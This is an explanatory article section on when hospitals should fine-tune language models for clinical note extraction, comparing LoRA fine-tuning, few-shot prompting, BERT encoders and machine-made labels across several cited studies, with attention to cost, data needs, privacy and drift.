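A small difference between models can be due to chance. Suppose MedGemma gets 12 of 100 test notes right that Gemma gets wrong, and Gemma gets five right that MedGemma gets wrong. MedGemma is seven points ahead, but if the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time. Given that result, the hospital could reasonably choose the model that runs faster or follows the schema more reliably.

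## When fine-tuning on labelled notes becomes necessary

If the best prompt on the best model a hospital can run still makes too many errors, the hospital can label some of its own notes and fine-tune the model on them. When researchers have tested the same model with prompting and with fine-tuning, the fine-tuned version has usually done better, often by a wide margin. But fine-tuning can fail badly, and the result is specific to one base model, one schema and the hospital's current way of writing notes.

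### What LoRA changes

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices, and each layer multiplies its input by several of them. In LoRA, developers freeze each matrix W and add a correction made from two much thinner matrices, A and B:

output = W × x + (α / r) × B × A × x

Here x is the layer's input, r is the rank, and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The number of trained parameters is r × (inputs + outputs), as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. At rank 16:

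trained parameters = 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072

parameters in W = 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

LoRA therefore trains one parameter for every 128 in the full matrix. Memory use falls by much less, because the frozen matrix still has to fit on the GPU. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trained parameters for GPT-3 but only a threefold reduction in memory. Many clinical teams save more memory by storing each frozen parameter in 4 bits.

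Each training example pairs a prompt and a note with the correct output, written as text. Suppose the model is about to write glipizide's status and gives "stopped" a probability of 60% and the correct word, "discontinued", 30%. The training software calculates the error as the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability, −ln(0.30) = 1.20, and adjusts A and B slightly to reduce it. If the probability rises to 90%, the error falls to 0.11. Over thousands of these adjustments, the model learns conventions that aren't in the prompt.

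The rank seems to matter little. Win and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B in eight configurations. At every rank from 8 to 64, F1 was about 0.79 when they added corrections only to the attention matrices, which combine information from different words, and about 0.81 when they also covered the other large matrices in each layer. Training took three to four hours on one GPU.

### Four report types and about 100 labelled reports each

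The Strata study, *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, is the best evidence that a small research team can fine-tune a model for clinical extraction. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on breast pathology, kidney pathology, prostate MRI and bone marrow reports from two US academic centres.

| Exact-match accuracy | Test reports | Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | GPT-4 (closed), zero-shot | Second annotator |
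|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast pathology | 294 | 42.9% | 91.5% | 84.0% | 75.5% |
| Kidney pathology | 72 | 75.0% | 87.5% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| Prostate MRI | 130 | 28.5% | 91.5% | 93.1% | 83.1% |
| Bone marrow pathology | 218 | 76.6% | 89.4% | 86.7% | 85.8% |
| Average | | 55.8% | 90.0% | 86.1% | 81.9% |

The fine-tuned model scored higher than the second annotator on all four report types, but that doesn't mean it extracts information more accurately. Both were scored against the first annotator's labels, and the model had probably trained on labels that followed the same habits. The second annotator, a medical student, had only the written instructions and some training. The team attributed about 49% of the disagreements between the two annotators to human error and 39% to ambiguous reports.

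The team trained the model on a quarter, half and all of each training set to find out how many labels it needed. A quarter was enough to match the second annotator on breast (about 100 reports), prostate (43) and bone marrow reports (72). The team tried nothing smaller, so the minimum may be lower. Matching the annotator on kidney reports took the whole training set of 95. These counts exclude the development reports, between 71 and 293 per type, which the team had also labelled and used for writing prompts and choosing settings. A hospital would therefore need more than 100 labelled reports in total.

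Each model took one to three hours to train on a single GPU, which cost $0.80 to $2.40 in the cloud. Accuracy depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to A and B. Average accuracy was 89.3% at a rate of 0.0001, 80.3% at a rate ten times smaller, and 5.0% at a rate ten times larger. A failure that large is easy to spot on development reports. Training one model on all four report types together caused a less obvious problem: its accuracy on kidney reports was 73.6%, slightly below the zero-shot score.

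The study had no few-shot arm, so it can't show how much of the 34-point average gain few-shot prompting would have achieved. Demonstrations would probably have helped most with prostate MRI, where Llama 3.1 8B seems to have misinterpreted the zero-shot prompt, an error that examples can often correct.

### The same model, prompted and fine-tuned

Three studies compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning on the same model. Win and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B reached an F1 of 0.46 with the best few-shot prompt and 0.81 after fine-tuning. Both methods used the same 7,446 labelled sentences, either as a pool of examples for the prompt or as training data. The prompted model listed too many entities, so its recall was higher than its precision. After fine-tuning, precision was higher than recall. For generic drug names, which the few-shot prompt already handled fairly well, fine-tuning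 raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.93.

In *ELMTEX*, Guluzade, Heiba and colleagues (2025) tested how well Llama models of five sizes could fill 15 categories from summaries of published case reports. Their few-shot prompts defined each category and included the labelled summaries most similar to the input.

| Entity F1 | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | not tested | 0.32 | 0.75 |
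| Llama 3.2 3B | not tested | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 | 0.72 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.65 | 0.74 | not tested |

A fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters beat a prompted one with 405 billion. GPT-4 drafted the labels for both training and testing, which makes the result less impressive. The small models could learn GPT-4's labelling patterns from about 54,000 training summaries, and matching those patterns raised their test scores. The team's manual check found errors in up to 11% of the labels, depending on the category.

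Chuang and colleagues had only 200 labelled dental notes to train on, which is closer to what a hospital can manage. They started from prompts the models had written themselves, which included definitions and examples, and then trained the models in two stages. The first, standard supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to reproduce the correct answers. The second, direct preference optimisation, trains it to favour the annotators' answer over one of its own mistakes on the same prompt.

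| Micro F1 on 1,000 notes | Prompted, with examples | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.780 | 0.730 | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.620 | 0.759 | 0.806 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.429 | 0.666 | 0.714 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.020 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the strongest prompted models worse. Qwen2.5-14B found more of the true items afterwards (recall rose from 0.76 to 0.90) but also extracted many more false ones (precision fell from 0.80 to 0.62). This may be because the training set had only three sentences without the item for every sentence with it, while real notes have well over 100 for some fields. The second stage raised precision to 0.95, but it also left Gemma 2 9B extracting almost nothing.

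A hospital extracting simple yes-or-no fields can probably skip preference optimisation after supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* concludes that supervised fine-tuning is enough for simple classification with well-defined criteria, and that preference optimisation helps more with complex tasks such as triage.

### Fine-tuned BERT or fine-tuned Llama

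A hospital that has labelled its notes can also use them to train a BERT-type encoder, which is much smaller and faster. Hu and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 1,413 notes from three sources, then tested them on those sources and on a fourth, the i2b2 notes, which they kept out of training. The scores below are exact-match F1 after fine-tuning.

| Task and source | Training notes from that source | BERT | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
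|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.921 | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| Entities, MTSamples | 96 | 0.833 | 0.869 | 0.876 |
| Entities, MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.855 |
| Entities, i2b2 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.872 |
| Relations, i2b2 | 0 | 0.703 | 0.739 | 0.744 |

With ample training notes, Llama was about one point better than BERT at finding entities. On the i2b2 notes, the 70B model was more than seven points better and the 8B model was five points better. Some of the i2b2 notes came from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the hospital that also supplied MIMIC, so they were not entirely foreign. BERT missed more entities overall but made fewer mistakes about where an entity starts and ends.

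BERT runs up to 28 times as fast as Llama, which matters for large archives. At the rates Hu and colleagues measured on UT Physicians notes, 100,000 notes would take BERT about three and a half days, Llama 3 8B about two weeks and Llama 3 70B about ten weeks, with the 70B model using two GPUs. BERT took longer to train, at 97 GPU hours compared with 39 for Llama 3 8B, because it went through the data 20 times instead of twice.

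Han and colleagues found a clearer advantage for larger models on Japanese case reports with 113 entity types, where no zero-shot prompt had scored above 0.337. After fine-tuning on 1,672 sentences, all eight models with at least 13 billion parameters reached a relaxed F1 of 0.88 to 0.91, compared with about 0.84 for the two BERT models. A model with 1.8 billion parameters only matched BERT. The larger models lost their advantage when the team limited output length, because a generative model has to write out every entity, while BERT only labels words already in the text.

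A model's zero-shot score was a poor predictor of its score after fine-tuning. LLM-jp-3.1-13B went from 0.04 to 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B from 0.32 to 0.91. Fine-tuning also removed the difference between medical and general models. With a zero-shot prompt, Med42-70B scored half as high as the general Llama 3.3 70B, but after fine-tuning the two reached 0.911 and 0.914. Han and colleagues did not test few-shot prompts, so demonstrations might have closed some of the gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned scores.

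The labelling took more work than the number of sentences suggests. If the training sentences were as dense as those in the test set, with about 30 items each, they held roughly 50,000 labelled items. Even with this much data, Med42-70B performed poorly on rare labels. It found 92% of findings that belonged to the patient but only 41% of those that belonged to someone else, which were about 15 times rarer in the test set.

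### Real reports with machine-made labels

A strong model can supply some of the labels. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this at Emory University. The task was to label any bleeding described in head-CT reports as acute, subacute, chronic or acute-on-chronic. In one version, GPT-4o labelled 2,000 real, de-identified reports. In the other, GPT-4o wrote 2,000 artificial reports, using three real ones as examples for each. The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on each set and tested it on 100 reports that radiologists had labelled.

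| Model | Macro F1 | Reports fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, zero-shot | 0.667 | 66% |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned on artificial reports | 0.645 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned on real reports | 0.845 | 85% |
| GPT-4o (closed), zero-shot | 0.850 | 86% |

Training on real reports brought Gemma level with GPT-4o, but training on artificial ones didn't help at any of the five training sizes tested. Mansuri and colleagues suspect that artificial reports lack the unusual wordings of real ones, though their test set was too small to check this. It was also too small for macro F1 to be very reliable, since about three quarters of Gemma's gain on that measure came from the subacute label, which applied to only five test reports. The rise in fully correct reports, from 66 to 85, is stronger evidence that training on real reports helped.

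The trained model also learned GPT-4o's mistakes. Both did badly on chronic bleeding (F1 of 0.46 and 0.48) because they confused it with old strokes and changes after surgery. A hospital that trains on machine labels therefore still needs human labels for testing, because testing against machine labels only measures how closely one model matches another.

In *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on more than 600,000 synthetic examples, which were questions and answers that Llama 3.1 70B had written about real discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. On questions based on the entry criteria of an apixaban trial, the 8B model's balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.93, while the 70B model scored 0.89. This doesn't contradict the Emory result, because the 8B model still trained on text by real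 clinicians. Together, the two studies suggest that machine-made labels are usable but machine-made notes are much riskier. Emory tested only one way of generating reports, so a better method might still work.

Woo and colleagues also found that a model's ability to recognize unanswerable questions depended on having such questions in its training data. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified 28% of the yes-or-no questions that could not be answered from the note. After training, it identified 88%, but a version trained only on answerable questions identified none. An extraction model trained only on notes that mention drugs could likewise learn to find a drug in every note, so the training set should include notes for which the correct output is an empty list.

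Cost is hardly an obstacle. Labelling the 2,000 Emory reports cost about $5 and training the final model cost about $1, not counting the time radiologists spent labelling 200 reports for development and testing. Legal terms may matter more. Woo and colleagues think that deploying a model trained on GPT-4's output probably breaches OpenAI's terms, which is one reason they used an open-weight model to write the examples. An open-weight model also lets a hospital produce training labels without sending any reports outside.

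### The argument for never fine-tuning

There is a reasonable case that a hospital should never fine-tune. Labelled notes are scarce, current models already have the medical knowledge, and staff can rewrite a prompt in minutes when the schema changes. Better models keep appearing, so a hospital that waits may get the improvement without fine-tuning. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, a study of Spanish records, notes that few-shot prompting has in some cases matched fine-tuning with a fraction of the labelled data.

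Labelled reports are scarce, but a hospital needs some even if it only prompts. It needs about 100 to tell whether the prompt works, and even that many give only a rough estimate. By the time it has that test set, it has written its annotation rules and trained its annotators, so the next 100 reports take less effort to label. It can't test a model on the reports it trained that model on, but it can get more out of a small collection by rotating them. With 200 labelled reports, it can train on 160 and test on the other 40, then repeat this four more times with a different 40 held out each time. Every report then serves as a test case for a model that wasn't trained on it.

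The scarcity argument is stronger for rare findings. If 2% of patients have a condition, 100 random reports contain about two cases, which is too few for training or testing. Very small training sets also give erratic results. In *A Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning Approach through Multitask Prompt Distillation and Decomposition* (2026), the scores of LoRA models trained on one or five clinical examples depended heavily on which examples were sampled. Five labelled notes are better used as examples in the prompt.

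GPT-4 scored 86.1% in the Strata study without any training, which suggests that a strong enough model may need no fine-tuning on ordinary reports. But fine-tuning mostly teaches a model the annotators' conventions, which more medical knowledge doesn't supply. Even Qwen3.6-35B, a 2026 model, did poorly on the Japanese reports with a zero-shot prompt. The same pattern appears outside patient notes. In *Applicability Condition Extraction for Therapeutic Drug-Disease Relations* (2026), which covers the conditions under which a drug treats a disease, larger models with two-shot prompts did much worse than fine-tuned smaller models. However, most of the direct comparisons use base models from 2024, and the gap may be narrower for a new model with well-chosen demonstrations.

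The strongest objection to fine-tuning is that prompts adapt faster. Training takes a few hours, but a new field needs new labels first, while a prompt needs only a new definition. The difference shrinks once testing is included, because changing a prompt can also cause errors in fields that used to work. Labelling now isn't wasted if a better model comes out later, because a hospital that keeps its labels can fine-tune the new model on them in an afternoon.

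The argument is convincing for a one-off study, a schema that is still changing, or fields where the prompted model already agrees with the annotators as well as they agree with each other. It is weak for a registry that will extract the same fields from hundreds of thousands of notes over several years.

### Costs after training

A model fine-tuned at one hospital can do badly at another. In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four encoders on US notes and on notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. They had labelled 200 of the Pakistani notes. The table shows the F1 for finding problems, tests and treatments.

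| Encoder | Tuned on US notes, tested on US | Tuned on US, tested on Pakistani | Tuned on Pakistani, tested on Pakistani | Tuned on Pakistani, tested on US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Local training recovered most of the loss, but the locally trained models did poorly on US notes. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 scored 0.91 on the Pakistani notes, which appears to favour prompting, but the team seems to have averaged its scores differently. The reported F1 is lower than both precision and recall, which can't happen when F1 is calculated from pooled counts.

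The same thing can happen more slowly inside one hospital. Even though a locally stored model stays the same, its accuracy can fall as the notes change, such as when a department adopts a new template or a new drug comes into use. Someone therefore has to label a fresh sample every few months and retrain the model if its score drops. Prompted models need this check too, but adding a line to the prompt may be enough to fix them.

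The matrices A and B also work only with the base model they were trained on, so moving to a newer model means training them again. Training a separate model for each question makes updates easier, because adding a field doesn't affect the existing ones. In the Strata study, separate models per question averaged 86.8% exact match, compared with 90.0% for one model per report type.

Fine-tuning also creates a privacy problem that prompting doesn't. Language models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training text, so a model trained on identifiable notes may contain patient data. Staff would have to retrain the model to remove one patient's data, whereas they can simply delete a demonstration from a prompt. Removing names and dates before training lowers the risk, but the hospital should still store the trained files under the same access rules as the notes and complete a privacy review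 before publishing them.

### Signs that prompting has reached its limit

The clearest sign that fine-tuning is needed is that the same mistakes keep appearing on the development notes after the team has defined the field, added a demonstration of the hard case and tried a larger model. Before fine-tuning, the team should check that two clinicians agree on how to label those notes, because otherwise the model will only learn one person's guess. Fine-tuning also can't recover a fact that is missing from the note, such as cancer stage in many of the Italian lung-cancer records.

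Some errors can be fixed without training by using code for part of the decision. Woo and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients had ever had an abnormal creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and got a balanced accuracy of 0.76. When they asked for the highest value instead and used a simple rule to compare it with the limit, balanced accuracy was 0.87.

Annotation conventions too extensive to write down in a page or two are a stronger reason to fine-tune. Annotators at one hospital may count "rule out pneumonia" as a suspected diagnosis in an emergency note but ignore it on a test request. A few such rules fit in a prompt, but 113 entity types require too many, and the Japanese models learned them only from thousands of labelled items.

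Prompted models are also poor at marking exact text boundaries, which matters for removing identifiers. In Lausanne, the small fine-tuned French model far outscored every zero-shot model on that task. On the Japanese reports, Llama 3.3 70B's F1 for exact wording was 0.16 with a zero-shot prompt and 0.88 after training. Fine-tuned models still made some boundary errors. One split "superficial dermis" into a tissue and a location where the annotators had marked a single tissue. If only boundaries matter and labels are plentiful, a BERT model is the cheaper choice.

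Finally, a hospital may lack the hardware for a model that works well with prompts alone. Fine-tuning can make up for much of the difference in size, as it did for the 1-billion-parameter Llama on the case summaries. Mansuri and colleagues estimate that training Gemma 3 12B needs 15 to 20 GB of GPU memory, which fits on one 24 GB card. A hospital with a single such card and 100 to 200 labelled reports can try it in a day, then compare the result with its best few-shot prompt on reports used for neither.
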